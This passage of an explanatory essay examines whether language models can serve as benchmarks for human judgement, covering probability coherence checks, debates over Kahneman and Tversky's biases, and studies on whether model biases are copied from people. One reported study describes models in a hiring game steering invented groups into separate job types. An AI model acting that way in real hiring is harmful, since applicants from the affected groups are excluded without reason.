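The size of each failure was the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. Failures counted only if they were at least as large as giving two opposite events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs.

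A forecaster can do well on these checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes the negation, evidence and paraphrase checks. By the conditions they list, it passes seven of the ten. It fails the conditional check, which requires the product of two answers to equal a third, because 50% of 50% is 25%. This may partly explain why the conditional check was the best guide to accuracy among the forecasters they tested. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Stronger models also tend to be better at everything, which would produce some correlation by itself. When the researchers forced a small model's answers to agree with one another, its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate.

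Newer models can follow these rules but don't always do so. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related events in 30 scenarios. When they put each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules more than half of the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the related questions in a single chat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and its smaller Gemma 4 in only one of the 30. The models could evidently make their answers agree when the earlier ones were in the same chat, a benefit that a court won't get if it opens a new chat for each case.

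The best current models do better even in separate chats, at least when the prompt contains all the evidence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on questions where the answer depends on something they have to infer. For example, a model reads a news source's track record and estimates the chance that the source is careful, the chance that its latest claim is true if it is careful, and the same if it is careless. Suppose the answers are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4. The chance that the claim is true should then be

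0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

If the model gives 0.85 when asked about the claim directly, its judgements conflict. On average, the direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. On Potash's main scale, the gap for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was about three times the gap for Opus.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, which separates noise from lasting conflict. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the gap. Gemini's gaps tended to persist across wordings, so asking again wouldn't help.

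In every model, the answers that conflicted more also tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash notes that part of this is arithmetic, because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. But the correlation makes the check useful to someone with no answer key, who can at least see which answers to distrust.

Finding out which of several conflicting forecasts is wrong takes more than the rules of probability. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of reconciling forecasts from a GPT-5.1 system that could search the news. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set of numbers improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile them made them perfectly coherent but 4% less accurate. The best method, which used a small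 model trained to read the written reasoning behind all the linked forecasts, improved the score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without that reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%. If one forecast rests on a recent news report and the other on a guess, the guess should be adjusted, but the rules of probability cannot identify which forecast is the guess.

The procedure still involves a model, because a language model wrote the linked questions in both of these forecasting studies. If it writes "Will the challenger win?" as the opposite of "Will the president win?", a forecaster who correctly allows for a third candidate will fail the check. Paleka and colleagues used another model to filter out such mistakes. Writing and filtering questions requires much less trust in a model than letting it evaluate a judge, and a person can easily check a sample of the questions.

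Testing people this way is harder. A model answers each question in a fresh chat, but a judge who has just put the risk of a missed court date at 0.6 will remember to put the chance of an appearance at 0.4. A fair comparison would need to spread the judge's questions over weeks or include the model's earlier answers in its prompts.

### When words and decisions come apart

People and models also make decisions, which may not match the probabilities they state. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four medical diagnosis tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. In one chat, they asked a model how likely a patient was to have a condition. In another, they asked it to diagnose the same patient with the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

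Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. In the separate chats, it diagnoses 20 of the 100. If the stated 30% reflected all the information the model had, those 20 should be no more likely to be ill than the other 80. If 12 of the 20 are ill, compared with 18 of the other 80, the decisions contain information that the stated probability doesn't. The test needs no assumption about how bad a missed diagnosis is, because a cautious doctor and a bold one should both pass it.

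The researchers tried GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability improved a statistical prediction of who was ill by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. A second test checked whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16, and only Llama on the fever task clearly broke the rule.

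Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities agreed with one another. Models that did well on decisions did not necessarily do well on this check. Grading a human judge only on stated probabilities could therefore be misleading, since a judge who is bad at putting risks into numbers may still jail the right people.

### Who decides what counts as an error

All of this assumes the rules are the right ones. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about that for more than forty years, mostly over the research on biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began.

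The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made the most sweeping objection in a 1981 essay, *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* He argued that the rules of good reasoning get their authority from what ordinary people find convincing on reflection. English grammar is similar, in that native speakers make plenty of slips, but it would be odd to discover that they all have the grammar wrong. On this view, an experiment can reveal slips, illusions or a lack of mathematical training, or show that the experimenter applied the wrong rule, but it can't show that people are fundamentally irrational.

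This weakens formal criteria less than it seems to. Cohen accepts that people make mistakes in particular cases, and a benchmark only has to detect those mistakes, whether they come from carelessness or from a deep flaw in the mind. Popular agreement also can't make a false belief true. Suppose everyone, after careful thought, believed that black had a 70% chance after five reds on a fair wheel with only those two colours. Their Brier score would still average 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for someone who said 50%.

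The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a narrower complaint. He credits Kahneman and Tversky's programme with making judgement under uncertainty a central topic of psychology, but argues that many of the supposed biases are not errors (Gigerenzer, 1991). In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, he objects to "unnecessarily narrow norms of sound reasoning" and argues that the mental shortcuts Kahneman and Tversky propose are too vague to explain anything (Gigerenzer, 1996). He also calls the norms "content-blind" because researchers impose them without first looking at what the problem is about (Gigerenzer, 2001).

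In his rain example, a person gives a probability of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. They may be thinking of rain anywhere in the city for the first figure and on their own street for the second, so both could be right. A researcher who calls this an error because the figures add up to more than 1 has not found out what the person meant.

*Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, a philosophical assessment of the dispute, distinguishes three of Gigerenzer's reasons for his critique. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to long runs of events, so no rule governs the chance of a single one. Even if single events have probabilities, the rules of statistics can conflict with those of ordinary conversation. Statisticians also disagree about which rules are correct. The paper concludes that Gigerenzer is less extreme than his opponents suggest, since he accepts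 that there are norms for single cases and objects that researchers assumed what those norms were.

### The conjunction problem

The most famous test case is a question that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Respondents read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

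Gigerenzer and others reply that the respondents interpreted the question sensibly. Nobody would describe Linda at such length if the description were irrelevant, and "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday English. When a question mentions both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, a listener may also take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. When researchers instead ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people break the conjunction rule.

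Kahneman and Tversky had already tested some of these explanations. They changed the plain answer to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was a feminist, and more than half of the respondents still preferred the conjunction. They also asked which statement people would rather bet on, and again more than half chose the conjunction, even though it could never be the better bet, a result that the word "probable" can't explain.

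In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) also deny that asking about frequencies makes the biases go away. In their 1983 work, for example, they asked some people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and asked others how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. The typical estimate was about 13 for the first question and 5 for the second, although every seven-letter word that ends in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

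Both sides seem partly right. Some of the 85% probably understood the question differently, so that figure overstates how many people reason badly. But the respondents who chose the worse bet were wrong on any reading of the question. The lesson for anyone who tests judges or models is to define the event as precisely as on a betting ticket, and to try another wording before calling an answer wrong.

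In 2000, Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed judging such disputes by looking at who gives the textbook answer. On the Linda problem and many others, students with higher scores on college entrance tests gave it more often. If the textbook rule were just psychologists' mistake, it would be strange for the most able students to share it. On some base-rate problems they found no such link, which suggests that the supposed right answer to those problems may need re-examining. This evidence is useful but hardly decisive, since entrance tests reward the same habit of ignoring context that Gigerenzer objects to, and the proof of the conjunction rule doesn't depend on who accepts it.

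### When thinking costs time

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) accept that the rules of probability describe the ideal answer, but point out that reaching it takes time and effort. In their view, a sensible mind uses the method that best balances the quality of the answer against that time and effort.

Suppose a judge estimates a risk by recalling similar cases. Each case takes 1 unit of time to recall, and the harm from error, measured in the same units, is 100/n, where n is the number of cases recalled. The total of harm and time is 10 + 10 = 20 for ten cases, compared with 1 + 100 = 101 for 100 cases. The total is lowest at ten, so the judge should stop there and accept a rougher estimate.

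This policy can produce incoherent answers without any bias. Suppose 30% of a group of defendants miss court, and 25% both miss court and leave town. A judge who recalls ten random cases to estimate the first figure, and another ten to estimate the second, will judge the combination more likely about 31% of the time. Potash cites work by Zhu and colleagues that explains much human incoherence in roughly this way. Random recall can't fully explain the Linda result, because its errors shouldn't lead 85% of people to the same wrong answer.

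The argument changes what deserves criticism more than what counts as an error. An estimate that breaks the conjunction rule is still wrong, even if the judge was right to spend no more time on it. A court that finds many such errors might do better to give its judges fewer cases than to reprimand them. Similarly, forecasters who sensibly shrink their estimates and then fail a test for bias may not deserve criticism. But researchers who have already seen the behaviour can make nearly any shortcut look optimal by adjusting their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes, so they need to measure these separately.

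### Beliefs and preferences

The Linda problem concerns beliefs about a fact, namely what Linda does for a living. Even when people don't know that fact, the laws of probability limit what they can reasonably say about it. Loss aversion is mostly a matter of preference, so formal criteria provide much less basis for judging it.

Someone who turns down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 gives up $50 on average. *Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a rationality benchmark for language models that includes measures of loss aversion, attitudes to risk and patience, alongside base-rate neglect and other mistakes about belief. But no fact about the world determines how much a person should mind losing $100, and someone who needs that money for rent is sensible to turn down the gamble.

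The case for calling loss aversion a bias is stronger when the choices come in a series. Over 100 such gambles, the average gain is $5,000 and the chance of ending up behind is less than one in 2,000. Someone who would take all 100 together but turns down each one as it comes gives up a near-certain profit. A defender of loss aversion can reply that people can't count on being offered another 99 gambles, and that a person with limited attention may do well to watch for losses first, because a large loss can be ruinous.

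A loss created by wording alone is a harder case for the defender. In Kahneman and Tversky's two-part choice, described earlier, many people gamble to avoid a loss but not to make a gain, although the possible outcomes are identical. This breaks the rule of invariance. The defender can say that losing feels worse than failing to gain, so the outcomes aren't really the same. This reply has some merit, because feelings are real consequences. But if every change of wording creates a new outcome, no two choices can conflict, and so no choice can break the rule. Rambachan's test of bail judges had the same problem, because it could not find mistakes without limiting what may shape a judge's preferences. The axioms don't specify which differences count, so somebody has to decide.

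Once that is decided, preferences can fail a formal test. Suppose a shopper buys four coffees and one tea for $9 in a week when coffee costs $2 and tea $1. The next week the prices are reversed, and she buys one coffee and four teas, again for $9. Each week, she could have bought the other week's basket for $6. If her tastes stayed the same and she prefers more to less, no ranking of the two baskets explains both choices. Andrews describes the economist Sydney Afriat's theorem that purchases fit some stable set of tastes if and only if they contain no cycle like this.

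Passing this test is not much of an achievement. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5, now a very old and weak model, averaged more than 0.997 out of 1 on an index of such consistency and scored higher than human participants in similar experiments. He stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals. He also warns that the choice of axioms matters. The strictest set rules out preferring a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, which many people consider good sense when they know little.

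Most decisions combine a belief with a preference, and a tester can examine the two separately. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, did this with cases from 20 public datasets. One concerns a student who may drop out. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, the college should help whenever the risk is above

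100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%.

Reversing the costs raises the threshold to 90.9%, so a 30% risk no longer justifies help. The risk estimate should stay at 30% in both cases, because the cost of support does not affect whether the student will leave. The small models the researchers tested often changed their estimates when the costs appeared, and made decisions that contradicted the estimates they had just given. When the researchers removed one of the costs from the prompt, the correct response was to give the risk and decline to decide.

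A benchmark for bail could work the same way. It could compare a judge's risk estimates with court records and test whether the judge applies one threshold to everyone, but it can't determine what that threshold should be. There is also reason to score beliefs and preferences separately when testing models, because the large models that Bini and colleagues studied answered most belief questions correctly but often had human-like preferences.

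### Fairness and mercy

Some criteria do deal with fairness, but they conflict. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) describe four pirates dividing a treasure in *Fair Like Us?*. One pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives items worth $73 to him. His share is proportional because it is worth at least a quarter of the total, or $59. But if he values another pirate's share at $90, the division fails a stricter rule, that nobody should prefer someone else's share to their own. Sometimes no division can meet the stricter rule. If two heirs want the same diamond and can't split it, whoever goes without will envy the other.

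Han and colleagues gave language models the same divisions and compared their answers with those of 150 people. The models agreed with individual people 55% to 67% of the time, and the newest, GPT-5.6 Terra, was no closer to people than some of the smaller ones. Models were more likely than people to insist on the strict rule. That makes them better judges of fairness only if the strict rule is right, and further calculation can't settle whether it is. None of these rules takes account of need or merit, so starving doesn't strengthen a pirate's claim.

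Formal criteria have the same gap in sentencing. If every judge in a court gives 28 months for a burglary that deserves 24, their sentences are coherent. No bookmaker can profit from them and no later event will prove them wrong, so formal criteria can't detect the four extra months any better than a model trained on those sentences can.

Mercy is even harder to judge by formal criteria. Suppose a judge takes six months off a burglar's sentence because the burglar looks after his sick mother. Under a rule that like cases must be treated alike, the reduction is wrong if caring for a parent is irrelevant to the sentence, and every other carer must get one too if it is relevant. The rule doesn't determine whether it is relevant. A judge may also believe that mercy shouldn't depend on a rule at all, and that a defendant can hope for it without being entitled to it. Two judges who act on that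 belief will sometimes treat similar defendants differently, and a consistency check will count the difference as an error.

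## Telling copied bias from lack of ability

Formal tests can reveal a model's mistake without revealing its cause. A model that overestimates how many defendants will miss court may have copied the bias from people, or it may be unable to work out the risk. The difference matters because a lack of ability should become less of a problem as models improve, while a copied bias may persist or even grow, since a better model can reproduce its training data more faithfully. A copied bias also hides the human errors that the benchmark is meant to find.

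Suppose a court's judges overestimate the risk by 10 percentage points. One model has inherited this bias and is also 10 points too high in every case. A second model is bad at the task, and is 10 points too high in half of the cases and 10 points too low in the rest. Both models are equally far from the truth. Every judge looks right when compared with the biased model. The second model is useless for checking a single decision, but over a thousand cases its errors cancel out, and the judges' estimates will average 10 points higher than the model's.

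Lack of ability can also cause errors that mostly go in one direction. People who can't work out compound interest in their heads usually guess too low, and a model that can't work it out might do the same without having copied anyone. As long as the model has this weakness, using it as a benchmark hides human errors as much as a copied bias would. The origin of the weakness matters mainly for predicting whether the next model will still have it and for knowing how to remove it.

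### A score for matched prompts

Much of the research on this question uses matched prompts. The researcher asks the model the same question twice, once plainly (the control) and once with an addition that should make no difference (the treatment). Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues built 30,000 such pairs for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). In one pair, a marketing manager decides how much to allocate to promoting a new service on social media, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The treatment first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. If the answer is higher than in the control, the 87% has probably acted as an anchor.

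In the version that Kraishan uses, the bias score is the size of the shift as a share of the scale:

score = k × (T − C) / R,

where C and T are the average answers to the control and the treatment, R is the distance between the ends of the scale, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction psychologists expect of people. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the addition made no difference on average.

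Now take two models and a question whose right answer is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Answers without anchor | Answers with anchor | Score | Mean squared error with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | 0 | 450 |
| Model B | 50 every time | 62 every time | 0.12 | 144 |

Model B is more accurate even when the anchor is present, but it is the worse benchmark for testing whether anchors sway people. A person who has seen the same anchor and answers 62 matches Model B exactly, while one who resists it and answers 50 looks 12 points too low. A single answer from Model A would be too noisy to help, but averaging many would remove the noise and give a figure close to 50, which would show that 62 is too high.

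This only works if the researcher keeps the sign of each shift. One pair of answers from Model A might be 35 and then 80, a shift of +45, and another might be 80 and then 35, a shift of -45. These cancel out in the average. If the researcher drops the minus signs before averaging, Model A's average shift is 24 points, twice Model B's. Malberg and colleagues included a program that answered at random as a baseline, and its average score was about zero with the signs and 0.54 without them. The 20 language models they tested averaged between 0.32 and 0.41 without the signs, but an unsigned average doesn't show how much of it is bias and how much is scatter.

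Their formula also differs from Kraishan's because it usually divides the shift by the larger of the two answers instead of the length of the scale. A move from 10% to 20% then scores 0.5 instead of 0.1, so comparing the size of scores across studies is unwise.

Model B's score of 0.12 shows that it is biased in the same direction as people, but it may not have learned the bias from them. The model may treat any number in the prompt as a hint because it lacks the knowledge to answer, in which case more knowledge would remove the bias. To find the source of the bias, researchers have to compare models that differ in some known way, or change what a model is given.

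### Comparing models of different sizes

If an error comes from lack of ability, larger models should make it less often. Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models, and seven of them can be compared fairly cleanly because they belong to one family, Qwen2.5. These range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table shows, for four of the seven, the percentage of answers consistent with each bias. Availability bias means judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and representativeness bias means judging it by resemblance to a stereotype.

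| Bias | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 36% | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Anchoring | 44% | 42% | 28% | 24% |
| Framing | 70% | 64% | 40% | 44% |
| Representativeness | 57% | 53% | 60% | 60% |

Availability bias seems to have come from a lack of ability that models have nearly overcome, while representativeness bias seems to be copied from human data. Across all 45 models, resistance to bias generally improved with size up to about 32 billion parameters, then levelled off.

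The table doesn't reliably support either reading. The study doesn't compare each answer with a control, so guesses can count as bias, and much of the improvement on availability may only reflect less guessing. On representativeness, some of the supposedly biased answers are probably right, as in the example of the therapist's clothes, so getting better at using evidence wouldn't make a model stop giving them.

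Malberg and colleagues, who did use controls, found no clear link between a model's size or general ability and how biased it was. Some biases were much stronger in GPT-4o than in the older and less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. For example, the score for anchoring rose from 0.35 to 0.60, and the score for loss aversion rose from 0.06 to 0.62. The rise in loss aversion fits Bini and colleagues' finding that stronger models had more rational beliefs but more human-like preferences. It is also what we'd expect if GPT-4o had learned the human pattern better. But OpenAI changed the training data, the tuning and the model itself between the two, and this comparison can't separate the effects of those changes.

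### Swapping the tuning data

In the experiment described earlier, Itzhak and colleagues varied pretraining and tuning separately by swapping the tuning data of two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They call this cross-tuning. OLMo's usual tuning data is Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5's is Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They tuned each combination of model and data with three random seeds, producing 12 tuned models. Thirty of the 32 biases came from Malberg and colleagues' collection.

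T5 and OLMo were chosen because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to let a conclusion's believability affect whether an argument seems valid, T5 scored 0.50 after its usual tuning and OLMo scored −0.32. If the tuning data had caused this difference, swapping the data should have swapped the signs. Instead, most T5-based models still scored positive and most OLMo-based models still scored negative.

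To compare whole patterns of bias, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. Models with different pretraining were on average 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. For tuning data, the difference was only 4%. The researchers also used the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are completely separate and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping them by tuning data gave 0.028, and grouping them at random gave 0.014. Pretraining matters more than tuning data, but 0.104 is still close to zero, so two models with the same pretraining can have quite different biases.

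The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned. This is reassuring because, to save money, the researchers had trained only a small set of added parameters in their own experiment and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Both shortcuts could have weakened the tuning data's effect.

The bigger problem is that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of human text. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and these differences are grouped with pretraining. A model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining too, so a capability gap would remain after the swap, just as a copied bias would. Cross-tuning can therefore show at what stage a bias arises, but not whether the model got it from people.

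Looking inside the model doesn't settle this either. *CogBias* used the numbers that a network computes on its way to an answer to tell prompts that encouraged a bias from prompts that discouraged it, with 97.8% accuracy. Altering these numbers to counteract the bias cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. In a Qwen model, counteracting biases of judgement such as anchoring in this way also lowered results on general tests by up to 19 percentage points, so these biases were hard to remove without damaging ability. The work suggests that biases have a stable basis inside the model and aren't only an effect of how a prompt is worded. But a bias that the network had developed by itself would need such a basis too, just as a copied one would.

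### Supplying human behaviour in the prompt

Retraining a large model on different data is very expensive, so Yechiam and Tarabeih described human behaviour in the prompt instead. They told GPT-4o and a Qwen2.5 model about a country with two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, they added that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a guaranteed 10 units of one currency and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

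The models took the certain option more often when it was in the currency that people liked. About 37.5% of them followed this human preference, and 17% still did when the certain option was only 5 units, half of what the lottery paid.

Copying people's preference isn't necessarily a mistake here, since there might be an unstated reason to prefer Tenits. So the next experiment removed the evidence that people preferred them. Its prompt reported that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were worth the same. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred in every written answer that people preferred Tenits.

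This error comes from both copying and a lack of ability, because a model that could work out why the choices were uninformative would have found no preference in them to copy. Better reasoning might therefore remove some biases that a model learned from people.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then tested loss aversion, measured as the weight given to a loss divided by the weight given to an equal gain. They told the models about an invented experiment in which people gave more weight either to losses or to gains. Both models' answers shifted towards the behaviour described, and the number of participants, 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference.

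Finally, they gave the models summaries of real studies that treat loss aversion as a bias. With no summary, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. This figure rose to 1.79 after a summary that reported 1.96 for humans, and fell to 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. Qwen's figure moved much less, to 1.17 and 1.05 respectively. When GPT-4o received the full text of the study that reported 1.96, its figure was 1.52.

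The dramatic shift in these last results may show obedience more than susceptibility to bias, because the prompt told the models to answer using "only" the information provided. A model that obeyed had little to go on except what people had done. The invented experiment had no such instruction, so it is better evidence. Even there, when GPT-4o answered all the gambles at once, the human results affected its answers only where the possible loss and gain were equal, which meant that copying people did not lower the expected payoff.

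All of this concerns copying from a prompt, and a model may not absorb its training text in the same way. Even so, a court that pastes colleagues' past sentencing decisions into the prompt to give the model context may turn a fairly independent check into an imitation of those colleagues.

### Giving a model longer to think

If a model is biased because it deliberates too little, more deliberation should reduce the bias. Kraishan tested this in 2026 with 30 of Malberg and colleagues' pairs of prompts, five for each of six biases. Seven models from four families answered each prompt ten times, and the models that deliberate did so under limits of up to 8,192 reasoning tokens. The study made 12,350 calls to the models, including some extra ones on anchoring.

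No model reliably became less biased as it reasoned for longer. The average scores for each bias are more interesting. In the table, "escalation of commitment" means putting more into a failing project because of what has already gone into it.

| Bias | Average score | Statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.16 | Yes |
| Availability | −0.04 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | No |
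| Confirmation | −0.14 | No |
| Framing | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | No |

If models simply copied people, the scores should all be positive. The models that Malberg and colleagues tested in 2024 on questions from the same collection did average 0.41 for framing and 0.33 for loss aversion. The two studies use different formulas, but that can hardly explain such a large reversal. Kraishan suggests that later training may have pushed models past neutral. A model that had learned to choose the highest average payoff would produce the reversed score for loss aversion, and many people wouldn't call that a bias.

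If Kraishan is right, developers can train a human bias out of a model, perhaps without meaning to. But five questions per bias is very few. Oddly worded questions could make all seven models lean the same way if the models interpret them alike, though Kraishan argues that an odd choice of questions wouldn't do this. The collection has been public since 2024, so the newer models' training data may include it.

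The amount of reasoning was also hard to control. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 tokens on average under the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 whatever the limit. The limits had little effect on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which used roughly 500 to 3,400. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a model reasoned at great length.

Price negotiations provide some evidence that reasoning helps models resist anchors. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model sell and another buy 161 items taken from online adverts. In some negotiations, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. They scored the buyer 1 if it got its target price and 0 if it paid the highest price it should accept. The table shows how much the high opening price lowered the buyer's average score.

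| Buyer | Loss without a warning | Loss with a warning about the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning model) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o until it received the warning. QwQ, which its developers built from Qwen2.5, was less influenced than Qwen2.5 by the high price in both conditions. These results suggest that deliberation is most useful once the model has been told which number to distrust, and Kraishan's standard prompts contained no such hint. The comparison tests bargaining as well as anchoring, because a seller's opening price is also a move in the negotiation. QwQ got better prices than Qwen2.5 even without an anchor, so it may just be better at bargaining.

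### Stereotypes about invented groups

A model can also develop a human-like bias that was never in its training data. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) from Princeton University and the University of Chicago had models play a hiring game that psychologists designed for people. The player fills 40 vacancies in an imaginary city. For each vacancy, the player picks one of four applicants, each from a different invented group (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The player then finds out whether the hire succeeded and gets a point if it did. Unknown to the player, every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

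There are four types of job, such as professional jobs that call for warmth (doctors, teachers) and ones that call for less (lawyers, bankers). The researchers measured how far each group ended up in particular types. If a group gets a fraction pⱼ of its hires in job type j, its score is

2 + Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

and the index is the average over the four groups. It is 0 when every group's hires are spread evenly over the four types and 2 when each group only ever gets one type. A group with half of its hires in one type and half in another scores 1.

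Choosing at random gives an index of 0.25, because 40 hires rarely spread out perfectly. People reached 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 1.79.

The cause seems to be too little exploration. Suppose a model hires a Tufa as its first doctor and the hire succeeds, as nine in ten will. At the next medical vacancy, it picks a Tufa again, because its only evidence about doctors is that a Tufa succeeded. It never gets evidence that a Weki would have done just as well. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) had already proposed this explanation for people's false stereotypes in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*.

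The models can't have learned these stereotypes from human text, since the groups don't exist. The groups' names didn't suggest them either, because the jobs each group got varied about as much between runs as between people. The general habit of sticking with an early success could still come from human text. But the models showed it much more strongly than people did, so it would have to be an exaggerated copy.

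Whether the models judged badly is debatable. Any sequence of hires earns 36 points on average, so a player loses nothing by always choosing Tufas as doctors. The groups are harmed because they end up in separate jobs for no reason, but the models earned no points for avoiding that. When Wu and colleagues added a bonus for variety, almost all the models spread the groups more evenly than random choice would. Asking the models to be fair worked less well.

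The experiment also shows that a bias can grow as models improve without being inherited from humans, so such growth is weak evidence of inheritance. Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than their predecessors did, even though there was no human stereotype to inherit. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku.

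A model's value as a benchmark depends on whether it learned from the same early results as the person it is judging. Suppose a firm's first two engineers from one university happen to fail. The hiring manager stops interviewing people from there, and a model that learns from the same hires stops recommending them. The model's recommendations will then match the manager's prejudice, although neither copied it from the other.

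### Questions the model has seen before

Well-known questions can make a model look less biased than it is, because it may have learned the right answers from textbooks. But the same books also report what most people answered, and a model that reproduces those answers will look more biased than it is. Matched prompts don't prevent either problem, because a model may recognise the famous trick in the treatment prompt and treat the control as an ordinary question.

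Researchers mostly deal with this by writing new questions, as Knipper and colleagues did. Malberg and colleagues designed the basic structure of each test and had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 management scenarios. They checked 300 of the completed tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the test. GPT-4o was also one of the models they tested, which may have given it an advantage, though they expected any advantage to be small.

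A model could recognise a question about whether to spend more than 87% as a test of anchoring, even if it had never seen that particular budget. A stricter check is to alter a famous question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In the Linda problem, a researcher could change "a bank teller and a feminist" to "a bank teller or a feminist". The longer description is now at least as likely as "a bank teller", because it includes every bank teller. A model that understands the rule will get this right, but one that has only memorised that the shorter answer is correct will still choose "a bank teller".

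### Removing one bias from the training text

The most direct test of whether a model copied a bias would be to train one on text without that bias. Researchers would prepare three versions of a large body of text: one complete, one with every passage in which people show anchoring removed, and one with the same amount of unrelated text removed instead. The third version is needed because training on less text could itself change a model. They would train several models on each version with different random seeds, tune them all the same way and then apply the matched-prompt test. If the models trained on the complete text score 0.12 for anchoring, copied bias and lack of ability predict different results for the others.

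| Training text | Score if the model copies anchoring | Score if it comes from lack of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Anchored passages removed | About 0 | 0.12 |
| Same amount of other text removed | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A result of 0.05 in the middle row would mean that copying accounts for a little over half of the bias. The researchers would also have to check that the models estimated equally well without an anchor, because the removal might have changed their ability too.

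Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different texts and rejected it as "costly and unrealistic". No one seems to have published such an experiment for any of the classic biases. Open training data such as Olmo 3's now makes one more feasible, and a small model might be enough for a first attempt.

Finding the passages would probably be harder than paying for the training. If a prosecutor asks for 40 months and the judge gives 34, nothing in the report of the case shows whether the demand influenced the judge. Estimates that other people's numbers have raised or lowered must be scattered through millions of prices, forecasts and reviews, and a program searching for them would need an unbiased estimate to compare each one with. The researchers would also have to decide whether to remove textbooks that describe anchoring. Yechiam and Tarabeih's results suggest that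 a model might copy the bias from such descriptions, but removing them would also take away the model's knowledge of how to avoid it.

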